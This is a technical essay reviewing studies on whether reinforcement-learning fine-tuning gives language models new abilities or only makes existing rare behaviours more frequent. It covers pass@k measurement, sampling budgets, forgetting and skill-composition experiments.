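Experiments on forgetting seem at first to favor the reweighting thesis. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on math, science questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with SFT and with RL, without a KL penalty. The RL models kept more of their earlier abilities than SFT models that performed equally well on the new task. For the language models, the researchers measured those earlier abilities on unrelated benchmarks.

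How much a model forgot depended closely on its KL divergence from the base model on the new task. A fitted curve accounted for 71 percent of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96 percent in a small image-recognition experiment. These figures use the divergence averaged over the base model's outputs, the reverse of the direction in the training objective. RL reached a given score with a smaller divergence than SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues gave the name RL's Razor to their thesis that, among the many ways to solve a new task, RL favors those closest to the original model.

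In the image experiment, outputs fall exactly into two kinds, even and odd. A small network classified handwritten digits, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct answers for a picture of a 4. Suppose the base model gives each of these five answers 16 percent, for a total of 80 percent. The closest model that is always right gives each 20 percent, at a divergence of 0.22 nats from the base model. A model that always answers 0 is also always right, but its divergence is 1.83 nats. The two models are identical when answers are grouped only as even or odd, so the 1.61-nat difference comes entirely from how they distribute probability among the even digits. One of the SFT versions was trained on labels that replaced every even digit with 0.

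Shenfeld and colleagues then computed the closest always-correct distribution for each image and used it to label data for SFT. The resulting models forgot even less than the RL ones, which suggests that the distribution a model ends up with matters more than the algorithm. On the science questions, methods that trained on the model's own current outputs stayed closer to the base model than methods that used fixed data, whether or not they also penalized wrong answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes RL's advantage to training on the model's own outputs, and finds that SFT gets much of the same benefit if developers generate fresh data at every pass.

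*Retaining by Doing* reports that training on data from the initial model alone wasn't enough to keep forgetting low. This seems to conflict with the theory. Rejection fine-tuning should cause very little forgetting because, as Shenfeld and colleagues prove, its samples come from exactly the always-correct distribution closest to the initial model. Perhaps a limited set of examples represents that distribution too poorly, and the network learns the examples instead.

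The theorem behind RL's Razor also assumes that the network can represent a suitable always-correct distribution and that the set of distributions it can represent has a convenient shape. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally lack that shape. Dymetman built a toy case where the first assumption fails. The outputs are sequences of three tokens, correct if the first token equals the last, but the fine-tuned model conditions each token only on the previous one. At $\beta = 0.1$ it put 97 percent of its probability on one of the nine correct sequences. Counting right and wrong answers would show near-perfect success but not the loss of variety.

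Results from real training are mixed. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) scored the variety of a small Qwen model's solutions. With a strong KL penalty ($\beta = 0.3$), variety on one planning task was 0.93, close to the starting model's 0.91, and pass@8 was 0.83. On a math task, the same penalty cut pass@8 to 0.21, compared with 0.82 for a method that kept rehearsing correct solutions found during training.

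RL's Razor thus claims that RL tends to find the solution closest to the base model, but the closest solution may still be far away. The nearest always-correct model is 0.69 nats away if the base model solves the task half the time, and 13.8 nats away if it solves the task once in a million attempts. A model 13.8 nats away would look very different to its users. Fine-tuning can therefore stay as close as possible to the base model and still produce a behavior that nobody had ever seen from the base model.

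### Properties that no single output has

The rule for kinds covers only properties that an observer can identify from one prompt and one output. Many interesting properties belong to the policy, meaning the probabilities the model assigns to outputs across all prompts. Consistency is one of them, and strategies and personas often involve other such properties.

Suppose a base model answers yes half the time to "Is Kilimanjaro higher than Mont Blanc?" and half the time to "Is Mont Blanc higher than Kilimanjaro?" One fine-tuned model always answers yes to both, and another always answers yes to the first and no to the second. On each prompt, both models are $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, from the base model, and both give an answer that the base model gave half the time. Only the second model's two answers are consistent with each other, and no way of sorting single answers will reveal this.

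One remedy is to treat the answers to a fixed list of prompts as one long output. If the list has 20 such pairs of questions and the base model answers each question independently with even odds, it is consistent on all 20 pairs about once in a million tries. Rewarding the correct answer to each question would make it consistent every time. The tilt would still accurately describe the change on each prompt, but the answers across the list would form a pattern that the base model almost never produced.

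## How rare must a behavior be before it counts as absent?

The softmax never gives an output a probability of zero, so anyone who says a base model lacks a behavior must mean that the behavior is very rare, but few people say how rare. In practice, researchers let the base model try a problem many times, and if any attempt succeeds, they count the solution as one the model already had. Their conclusion often depends on the number of attempts, which ranges from 16 to 16,384 in published studies.

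### Attempts and averages

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with a small probability $p$, pass@k reaches one half when $k$ is about $0.7/p$ and 95 percent when $k$ is about $3/p$. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a pass@1 of 0.1 percent and a pass@1024 of 64 percent.

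Researchers don't know $p$, so they draw $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The pass@$k$ estimate for a problem is the share of all groups of $k$ attempts, chosen from the $n$ sampled, that contain at least one correct attempt. With ten attempts, two of them correct, 64 of the 120 possible groups of three contain a correct attempt, so pass@3 is 53 percent. When $k$ equals $n$, the estimate is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. A single lucky sample can therefore change a problem's result from 0 to 1 at the right-hand end of the pass@$k$ curve, where $k$ is largest, and people cite that end in arguments about novelty.

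Pass@k became the standard test because accuracy on one attempt mixes two kinds of progress. A model whose accuracy doubles may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Giving the base model many attempts at each problem should reveal which problems it could already solve.

Rare successes also matter for a theoretical reason. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) defines coverage as the probability that a pretrained model places on high-quality responses. It argues that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for success in both post-training and best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the best. Cross-entropy, the average next-token prediction error that developers normally track during pretraining, can predict poorly how well later training will go.

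Researchers average pass@k over a benchmark, which can mislead. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20 percent of attempts and another in 1 percent, and RL changes these rates to 90 percent and 0.01 percent. Average pass@1 rises from 10.5 to 45 percent. But average pass@256 falls from 96 to 51 percent, because the base model almost always solves both problems within 256 attempts, while the RL model nearly always misses the second.

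On any single problem, the model with the higher success rate is ahead at every $k$. So if the RL model leads at small $k$ and trails at large $k$, RL must have lowered its success rate on some problems. But RL could still have raised the success rate on a few others from one in a million to one in two, and on a large benchmark the losses would hide those gains.

### The experiment that set the terms

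Most later work responds to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared RL-trained models with the models they started from. In mathematics, the starting models were base versions of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B, and the six benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems to the AIME. In programming and visual reasoning, the starting models had already had some fine-tuning, because RL straight from a base model tends to be unstable in those domains. Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples. The largest $k$ was 128 on most of the bigger math benchmarks and 1,024 on the two small competition sets.

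The RL models solved more problems at small $k$, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then pulled ahead. On Minerva, a set of science and math questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at $k = 128$. The pattern was the same on programming and visual problems.

Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems. The RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about fifty programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL does not extend a model's reasoning ability beyond that of its base model.

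Their own results are more mixed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six RL algorithms, and all six trained models beat the base model at pass@256 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. On 821 problems held out from the training set, three of the models scored slightly above the base model and three scored below it. Longer training made the narrowing clearer. Between steps 150 and 450 of one GRPO run, pass@1 on the held-out problems rose from 25.1 to 28.3 percent, while pass@256 fell from 68.3 to 63.9 percent.

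A further test used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model, averaged over its tokens. For two AIME problems, the RL model's answers had no higher perplexity under the base model than the base model's own more typical answers. This is weak evidence that the base model would have written them, because one very unlikely token barely changes the average. If a model gives every token of a 1,000-token answer a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 1.25. If one of those probabilities drops to one in a million, the perplexity rises only to 1.27, although the answer becomes 800,000 times less likely.

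The comparison with distillation, which is SFT on a stronger model's outputs, is more persuasive. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on answers from DeepSeek R1 scored well above its base model at every k tested. So pass@k can show an expansion in what a model can solve, and in these experiments RL mostly didn't produce one.

### Lucky guesses

A correct answer may be a guess, and more attempts give a model more chances to guess correctly. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked them at random would have a pass@1024 of 64 percent. Language models don't guess uniformly, and sensible guesses would do better than random ones on some problems. With enough attempts, a base model whose wrong answers vary might therefore overtake an RL model that repeats the same wrong one.

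Yue and colleagues addressed this objection in two ways. They first asked the base model for AIME answers without any reasoning and removed the problems it got right occasionally but less than 5 percent of the time. The curves for the remaining 18 problems looked much the same as before. They then read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved.

| Benchmark | Base model: problems with sound reasoning at least once | RL model |
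|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, after the filter | 5 of 6, plus one unclear case | 4 of 6 |
| Visual math | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The numbers are small, but they make it hard to attribute the base models' late gains to guessing alone. The programming results support this too, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by accident.

Judging reasoning is difficult. One base-model solution that Yue and colleagues present as correct concerns a town of 900 residents and asks how many own all four of certain items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then calculates 437 plus twice 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer of 73 is right. Because the method is sound, a lenient reader could credit the base model with the strategy, but a strict one would reject the solution as a derivation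 because of the errors.

A stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and RL looks better by that standard. But a person or model must grade thousands of arguments, and judging by the arithmetic above, a grader could easily miss something.

### ProRL, gains and losses

*ProRL* (2025) makes the best-known claim on the other side. Liu, Diao and colleagues ran RL for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks, starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a stronger model's outputs. They reported that on some tasks the starting model failed however often they sampled it, while the RL model succeeded every time.

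Their recipe periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with a recent version of the model in training. After each replacement, the penalty applies to change from the new reference, so the model can move further from the original. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, one tilt can multiply a probability by at most about 22,000, but two in succession can multiply it by up to about 485 million. This kind of training could in principle make a behavior common even if it started out too rare for a single tilt to do so.

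Liu and colleagues also measured how much the models' text overlaps with a large body of pretraining documents, and they took lower overlap after RL as a sign of novelty. But base models already write long passages that appear in no document, so low overlap doesn't show that the base model couldn't have written the text.

Retests of ProRL were less favorable. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared which problems ProRL and its starting model each solved at least once, allowing up to 8,192 attempts on math problems and up to 2,048 on most others. Of 3,404 questions, the second released version of ProRL solved 48 that its starting model missed, and missed 175 that the starting model solved. For the first version, the figures were 36 and 163.

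Some of the turnover is due to chance. If a model succeeds once in $n$ attempts on average, a run of $n$ attempts has a 63 percent chance of containing a success, and two such runs of the same model disagree 47 percent of the time. But chance disagreements would split evenly between gains and losses, so they can't explain a split of 175 to 48, though they could account for some of the 48.

A few of ProRL's gains persisted as the number of attempts, $k$, grew. On three kinds of puzzle, including a graph-coloring task, the RL model kept its lead at the largest $k$ that Wu and colleagues tried. On another version of graph coloring, the RL model was right 96 percent of the time on one attempt, against 12 percent for the starting model, but both reached 100 percent by 2,048 attempts. A user who runs the model once would notice the gap at one attempt but not that it closes with more attempts.

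Wu and colleagues also found that the starting model had often failed because of its answer format. Asked to factorize 561, it might write "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" where the checker accepted only "3 × 11 × 17". ProRL had trained on puzzles from the same collection and had learned the format the checker accepted. Wu and colleagues therefore clarified the instructions and made the checker more tolerant before comparing the models, which made the comparison fairer to the starting model. Some solutions that seem absent under a strict checker may only have been written in the wrong format.

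### Early checkpoints and search tools

The answer may depend on how the model was trained before RL. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied RL to checkpoints saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens, RL raised pass@1 on grade-school math from about 2 to about 18 percent and also raised pass@32, though some runs that early did not improve. When they ran SFT first, RL still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32, and they suggest that SFT is what constrains exploration.

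The evidence doesn't establish that sharpening is a side effect of SFT. Yue and colleagues' math models went straight from pretraining to RL, and their curves still crossed, at tens or hundreds of attempts. A largest $k$ of 32 may be too small to reach the crossing. Bansal and colleagues also had to show the untrained copies eight worked examples, because those copies couldn't reliably follow instructions, while the trained models got none. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to answer in the expected form.

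A model that uses tools can be limited by the number of rounds of tool use in each attempt as well as by the number of attempts. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) propose PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each attempt may use up to $T$ rounds of search. For example, a model asked for the nationality of a film's director has to find the director before it can look up the nationality, so unless it guesses, it will fail however many attempts it gets if each allows only one search.

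They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, once with reinforcement learning (GRPO) and once with SFT, and tested it on 100 questions of this two-step kind. With 64 attempts and up to five rounds of search, the starting model solved 77, the RL model 81 and the SFT model 73. On a single attempt, the starting model solved 36.3 percent and the RL model 33.5 percent. The RL model overtook the starting model at about four attempts and the gap then widened, which is the reverse of the pattern in mathematics.

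The result is interesting, but the evidence for it is weak. The RL model gained five questions and lost one, and six fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 22 percent of the time. On math problems, which the researchers left out of training as a control, it gained three and lost three.

Zhai and colleagues define an expansion as solving a problem that the starting model can't solve at any sampling budget. No problem meets that definition for a softmax model, so they actually measured whether the model failed in all 64 attempts. They claim that RL teaches new capabilities, but also conclude that it reweighted strategies the model already had, favoring those that more often led to a right answer. Both can be true because the first claim is about questions and the second is about strategies. The model may have failed a question in all 64 attempts even though it was already using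 the strategy for answering it.

The two studies that counted gains and losses for both SFT and RL disagree about which is better:

| Source | Test | Attempts | Training | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Minerva | 256 | SFT | 28 | 18 |
| Wu and colleagues | Minerva | 256 | RL (DAPO) | 12 | 34 |
| Zhai and colleagues | Two-step search | 64 | SFT | 3 | 7 |
| Zhai and colleagues | Two-step search | 64 | RL (GRPO) | 5 | 1 |

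The variety of the example answers probably matters more than whether the model is trained with SFT or RL. In Zhai and colleagues' study, the SFT model tried about 15 different sequences of searches in 64 attempts, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 for the RL model. Bansal and colleagues found that SFT did about as well as RL at pass@8 and pass@32 when the training examples had one worked solution per problem, and did better on both when they had about 23.

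### What a run of failures shows

Other papers draw broad conclusions from few samples per problem. *KARL* (2026), a study of search agents, treats it as direct evidence of expansion when training yields solutions to training prompts that the starting model failed in all 16 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes the opposite from a roughly three-dollar experiment in which pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633: "RL sharpens. It does not expand." Those figures are consistent with a drop from 20 to 19 problems solved out of 30.

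A run of failures gives only an upper bound on the success rate. After $n$ failures in a row, we can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is roughly $3/n$.

| Failures in a row | Success rate could still be as high as | Study with this budget |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | *KARL* |
| 32 | 8.9% | Bansal and colleagues |
| 64 | 4.6% | Zhai and colleagues |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | Yue and colleagues, on the AIME |
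| 8,192 | 0.037% | Wu and colleagues, on math problems |

A behavior that occurs in one response out of six could easily look absent at the top of this table. The test is demanding at the bottom, but a larger $k$ makes the reweighting thesis easier to satisfy. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large $k$, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. As $k$ grows without limit, a model that samples from the full softmax solves every problem, and the claim that RL adds no solvable problems becomes true of every model.

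They reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is few enough for anyone to run. This is a fair defense of their positive findings, since a base model that solves a problem in 500 tries didn't need an astronomical number of them. The defense is weaker for problems the base model failed, because a cutoff of 1,024 attempts is only a convention.

### Absent for the evaluator, present for the trainer

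Training can draw far more samples than an evaluation. Yue and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 128 problems at every training step, which comes to 1,024 responses per step and 128,000 after 125 steps.

Take a behavior that appears in one response out of 100,000. An evaluator who draws 1,024 samples will see it with probability

$$1-(1-10^{-5})^{1024} \approx 1.0\%,$$

and will almost certainly report it absent. The chance that it occurs at least once in training is

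$$1-(1-10^{-5})^{128{,}000} \approx 72\%.$$

If the reward favors a rare behavior, training can make it common. The evaluator will call the result a new behavior, although the trainer's logs will show that it already occurred and became more frequent.

This calculation assumes that the behavior can occur on any problem, as the habit of checking an answer by substitution can. A solution to one particular problem can appear only in responses to that problem. Yue and colleagues spread their samples over 2,000 problems, so 128,000 responses come to about 64 per problem, and the chance of hitting a one-in-100,000 solution to a given problem is 0.06 percent. An evaluator who makes 1,024 attempts at the problem is more likely to find that solution than the trainer is. Whether the trainer or the evaluator is more likely to find a rare behavior therefore depends on whether the behavior is described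 as a general habit or as a solution to one problem.

A single occurrence also may not be enough for training to make the behavior common. In a group of eight responses with one success, GRPO gives the successful one a weight of about +2.6, but one update may raise the behavior's probability only slightly. In the example, the behavior would occur 1.28 times on average if its probability never changed. Training may end before the behavior occurs again, or may make another successful behavior so common that this one stays rare.

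Training can also raise a solution's probability without ever sampling it. A long solution that the model almost never produces in full can become common once practice on easier problems has made each step more reliable, even if training never rewarded any solution to that problem.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) comes close to testing the gap between evaluator and trainer. It studies RL on factual questions and finds that RL models lead clearly at up to 64 attempts, though their lead narrows toward 256. It interprets this as RL making suppressed knowledge easier to reach, not adding facts. One of its training sets consists of questions labeled "inaccessible@128". An evaluation that stopped at 128 attempts would count answers to these questions as absent, but a trainer can reinforce them if they appear later.

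Tying the cutoff to the training budget can make it less arbitrary. If training will draw $N$ relevant samples, reward can act on a behavior with a probability well above $1/N$, but probably not on one with a probability far below it. To be 95 percent confident that a behavior's probability is below $1/N$, an evaluator has to draw about $3N$ samples without seeing it. For the 128,000 responses above, that means 384,000 samples, far more than the few thousand attempts per problem in these studies. A developer who wants to know which behaviors training might amplify would need about that many samples.

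### Tails and barriers

Accessible support, Li and Liu's term for what a model can produce within a practical budget, allows for this dependence on budgets. They divide target behaviors into four regimes:

| Regime | Where the behavior stands before fine-tuning | What training has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | The model produces it readily, and the examples or preferences show it well | Make it more stable |
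| Tail | It's rare, but turns up under heavy sampling | Select the rare successes and amplify them |
| Barrier | It lies behind a series of unlikely intermediate steps | Change how the model generates attempts, for example with search or rewards for single steps |
| Unsupported | Neither the examples nor the model's own attempts reach it | Supply new information, tools or a better starting model |

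They count the first two as elicitation and treat barrier crossing as the main way RL can contribute to creation. A softmax model gives every output a nonzero probability, so in practice "unsupported" has to mean that the probability is too small for any available method.

The line between tail and barrier is less clear than it looks in the table. Under ordinary sampling, a behavior that requires five unlikely steps is a very improbable output. If each step has a probability of 1 percent, all five together have a probability of one in 10 billion, and a trainer who rewards only finished solutions will never see the behavior. But if a program can recognize a correct step and keep it, the model needs about 100 tries per step, or 500 in all. The base model's probabilities are the same in both cases. The difference is whether anybody can check partial progress, which pass@k on finished answers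 does not measure.

Li and Liu acknowledge that these regions are relative to the base model, the decoding method, the evaluation signal and the computing budget. One of Wu and colleagues' puzzles shows the dependence on the evaluation signal. The starting model sometimes wrote a palindrome with spaces between the letters, as "k h g a g h k", but the checker required "khgaghk". Once Wu and colleagues had the program remove the spaces, such answers counted as correct, and the model's measured support grew without any training.

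## Is a new combination of known skills a new skill?

A model that fails a task in all of a thousand attempts may still be able to do each part of it. Many of the experiments that researchers cite as proof that RL teaches something new start with such a model, which then learns to combine the parts. Defenders of the reweighting thesis reply that nothing new has appeared, since the model could already do each part.

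### Parts and wholes

There is a good argument that combining known skills is not enough to make a new one. Every output combines tokens that the base model already knows, so if combining known parts were enough, every unfamiliar sentence would be a new skill. The thesis that fine-tuning only reweights a pretrained model would then be trivially false of every model, just as it is trivially true when behaviors are defined as exact strings.

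Being able to do each part of a task isn't always enough to do the whole. A pianist who can play each hand's part of a piece may be unable to play them together. Similarly, someone who can work out $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ can't necessarily work out $g(f(x))$, which also requires seeing which function comes first, remembering its result and using it as the input to the other.

In *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1982), the psychologist John Anderson described how practice merges steps that regularly follow one another into one larger step, so that people get new skills partly by combining old ones. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that human thought is systematic, so anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They argued that nothing built into neural networks guarantees this property. If a language model were fully systematic, having the component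 skills would be enough to combine them, and there would be little point in calling the combinations new. If it isn't, combining skills is a further ability that a model may or may not have, and experiments can test for it.

### More combinations than a corpus can hold

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), by Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal, argues mathematically that models can combine skills in ways they have never seen. It treats each piece of text as a random combination of basic skills. A corpus contains many examples of each skill but only a small fraction of the possible combinations, because there are $\binom{N}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ skills from $N$. With 1,000 skills, there are about 41 billion sets of four and 8 trillion sets of five. Under the theory's assumptions, a model can become competent at combinations that appear in no training text, and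 the number of skills it can combine roughly doubles when the model grows tenfold.

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, turned the idea into a test. They drew $k$ skills at random from a list of 101, which included metaphor, red herring and modus ponens, and added one of 100 topics, such as sewing or dueling. A chatbot had to write a few sentences on the topic that used every skill. GPT-4 graded the texts for the scores given here, including its own. In the strictest version, the researchers dropped 17 common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the text mentioned by name. GPT-4 got full marks 12 percent of the time with five skills and 8 percent with six, while Llama 2 70B Chat never got full marks with three.

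To find out how many of these combinations GPT-4 could have read, Yu and colleagues estimated their frequency in a large public corpus. Suppose a sentence shows a given skill with probability $p_s$ and concerns a given topic with probability $p_t$, and the corpus has $L$ sentences. An average combination then occurs about

$$p_s^k\, p_t\, L$$

times. Their upper estimates are 0.0144 for $p_s$, 0.0022 for $p_t$ and 50 billion for $L$.

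| Skills combined | Occurrences of an average combination, at most | GPT-4's full marks | Share of successes that must be unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.7 | 48% | No guarantee |
| 5 | 0.07 | 12% | About 42% |
| 6 | 0.001 | 8% | About 99% |

The corpus can contain at most 7 percent of the possible combinations of five skills. GPT-4 succeeds on 12 percent, so it must succeed on at least 5 percent that the corpus lacks.

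The figure for five skills is sensitive to the size of GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI hasn't published. If the data were twice the size of the public corpus, the 7 percent would become 14 and the guarantee would no longer hold. The result for six skills would hold even with a tenfold increase. The calculation also assumes that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs.

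Judging by this result, GPT-4 does more than repeat combinations it has read. A combination's absence from the training data is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning taught the model anything, as is the absence of an exact string. GPT-4 had also undergone both pretraining and fine-tuning, so its score doesn't show which of them supplied the ability. To learn what fine-tuning added, researchers have to check whether the model could produce the combination before fine-tuning.

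### Twenty-five string functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, controlled what the model knew before their experiment. They wrote 25 functions that alter strings of characters and gave them meaningless names so that the model couldn't guess what they did. For example, `func_15` puts each character between angle quotation marks, and `func_16` deletes a character that repeats the one before it. A model that knows both functions still has to apply them in the right order. Applied to "aab", `func_16` gives "ab", which `func_15` turns into "«a»«b»". In the other order, `func_15` gives "«a»«a»«b»", which `func_16` leaves unchanged because no two neighboring characters match.

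The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct all 25 functions one at a time. They showed it each definition, collected its correct worked answers and trained it on those answers with the definitions removed. They then split the functions into two groups, using only one for the second round of training and testing the model on combinations of functions from the other. The model had learned every function in the test but had not been trained to combine them.

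The type of second-round training made a very large difference:

| Second round of training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

In the main comparison, RL on nested pairs of functions, with or without single-function problems added, raised accuracy on three-function problems from about 5 percent to 30 percent and on four-function problems from 1 percent to 15 percent. The reward depended only on the final answer, and no training problem nested more than two functions.

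RL improved the model's ability to apply a function inside a nest. The results partly fit the simpler explanation that RL made each step more reliable. If each function in a nest succeeds independently, 30 percent accuracy on three functions implies 67 percent per function, which predicts 20 percent on four, not far from the observed 15 percent. But the reliability that improved can't be that of the functions on their own. RL on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90 percent, yet the resulting model solved almost no three-function problems. It would have solved 73 percent if nesting made no difference.

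The errors support the same conclusion. Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the responses to three-function problems. Before the second round of training, more than half of the responses ignored the nesting, for example by working out only one function, and more than a third misread its structure. Rejection fine-tuning on pairs and RL on single functions left this pattern largely unchanged. After RL on pairs, no response ignored the nesting, and 55 percent read the structure correctly but got a single function wrong.

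This result may also have a more mundane explanation. Nested function calls are everywhere in computer code, so Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct must have been trained on them in pretraining. The first round of fine-tuning used only single-function problems, which may have taught the model to stop after one function. If so, RL on pairs would partly have undone a habit that the first round created. Testing the original Llama model on nested functions, with the definitions in the prompt, would help settle this. The failure of rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs would still need an explanation, because practice on pairs should break the habit under either method.

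### A different task, and a hidden gain

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the ability to combine skills would transfer to Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers. They gave one model first-round training on both the string functions and basic Countdown. It solved about 17 percent of puzzles with three numbers. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20 percent, and RL that included pairs of string functions raised it to 35 percent. On puzzles with four numbers, the model trained on pairs solved about 6 percent, while the others stayed near zero. None of the models had done RL on Countdown. A model that had practiced pairs of string functions but had never been taught Countdown failed completely.

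The transfer is remarkable because string editing has little in common with arithmetic, and it suggests that the model learned something more general than a set of function pairs. But the model could already solve three-number puzzles 17 percent of the time, so on those puzzles RL made an existing behavior more frequent.

The researchers use their results to challenge the pass@k studies, in which the RL model's lead shrinks as the number of attempts grows. They found the same shrinking lead on problems with one or two functions, but on harder problems the lead grew. With five functions, it rose from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems can therefore hide a real gain on the hard ones, which the researchers call the "reranking illusion."

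Suppose a benchmark has 90 two-function problems and 10 five-function problems. The RL model's lead over the starting model falls from 40 points to zero on the two-function problems and rises from 4 points to 25 on the five-function problems, so its overall lead falls from 36.4 points to 2.5. Anyone who saw only the totals would conclude that RL had reweighted what the starting model could already do.

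The illusion can explain a shrinking lead, but not the crossing curves in the study by Yue and colleagues. Those curves can cross only if RL made the model worse at some problems.

### When no correct combination turns up

A combination that never occurs in training can't earn a reward. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, built a framework around this difficulty and measures two things before any RL takes place. Full-solution support is the chance that the model produces a complete correct solution within the largest feasible number of attempts. Primitive coverage is its accuracy on the weakest of the component skills, which Qu calls primitives:

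$$\hat{c}(x) = \min_j q_j(x),$$

where $q_j$ is the probability that the model carries out step $j$ correctly when a prompt supplies the input and names the operation. Together the two measures give four cases:

| | Parts reliable | Parts unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete solutions turn up** | Amplification: RL makes them more frequent | Mismatch: check the measurements |
| **Complete solutions don't turn up** | Composition-limited: the model has to learn to combine | Acquisition-limited: the model has to learn the parts |

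Qu tested the framework with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Starting from 48210, F gives 82104, and G then gives 12104. Each problem required two to four operations, including at least one F and one G, and a program checked every intermediate string. Qu trained three small models on different mixtures of single operations and worked combinations, then ran the same RL procedure on each. The tests used 150 problems, with 64 attempts at each.

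| Training before RL | Model | Accuracy on G alone | Problems solved in 64 attempts, before RL | Accuracy on one attempt, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F and G separately | Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 0% | 0% → 0% |
| | Gemma-3-1B | 100% | 0% | 0% → 47.6% |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 18.0% | 6.4% → 45.2% |
| | Gemma-3-1B | 100% | 63.3% | 54.8% → 97.9% |
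| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 7.3% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F only, then 300 combinations | Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 3.3% | 0.3% → 17.2% |
| | Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 2.0% | 0.1% → 23.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1% | 9.3% | 0.5% → 39.9% |

Before RL, the models in the top three rows all performed both operations perfectly but solved none of the problems. RL did not improve the two Qwen models, but it raised Gemma's solve rate from zero to almost half. Qu later found in the training logs that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before RL began.

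Six successes in 128,000 attempts is about one in 21,000. At that rate, the 9,600 test attempts would all fail 64 percent of the time, so the score of zero was unsurprising. An evaluator would have reported that Gemma couldn't combine F and G, even though a trainer would have found a few successes to reinforce. So whether Gemma's new ability counts as created or elicited depends on which set of problems one looks at.

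After RL, Gemma solved 47.6 percent of the problems with one attempt and 50.0 percent with 64 attempts, averaged over three training runs. These figures are so close that in any one run, the model must have solved almost every problem either nearly always or never. That would fit a model that had learned some sequences of operations and not others.

Knowing both F and G made combinations of them much easier to learn, though that knowledge alone produced almost no correct combinations. After 100 worked examples of combinations, the models that had learned F and G separately solved between 7 and 63 percent of the problems within 64 attempts. The models that had learned only F solved none after the same 100 examples, and RL didn't help them.

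### A skill that shows only in use

The models in the bottom three rows of the table had seen G only inside worked combinations, and they failed almost every time Qu asked for G alone. Yet each of them had solved some complete problems before RL. The program checked each intermediate string, so every one of those solutions contained a correct G.

These models lacked skill G by Qu's measure of primitive coverage, since the weakest part scored about zero. They would therefore count as acquisition-limited, and the remedy would be to teach them the missing part. But RL raised their single-attempt accuracy to between 17 and 40 percent without any further examples.

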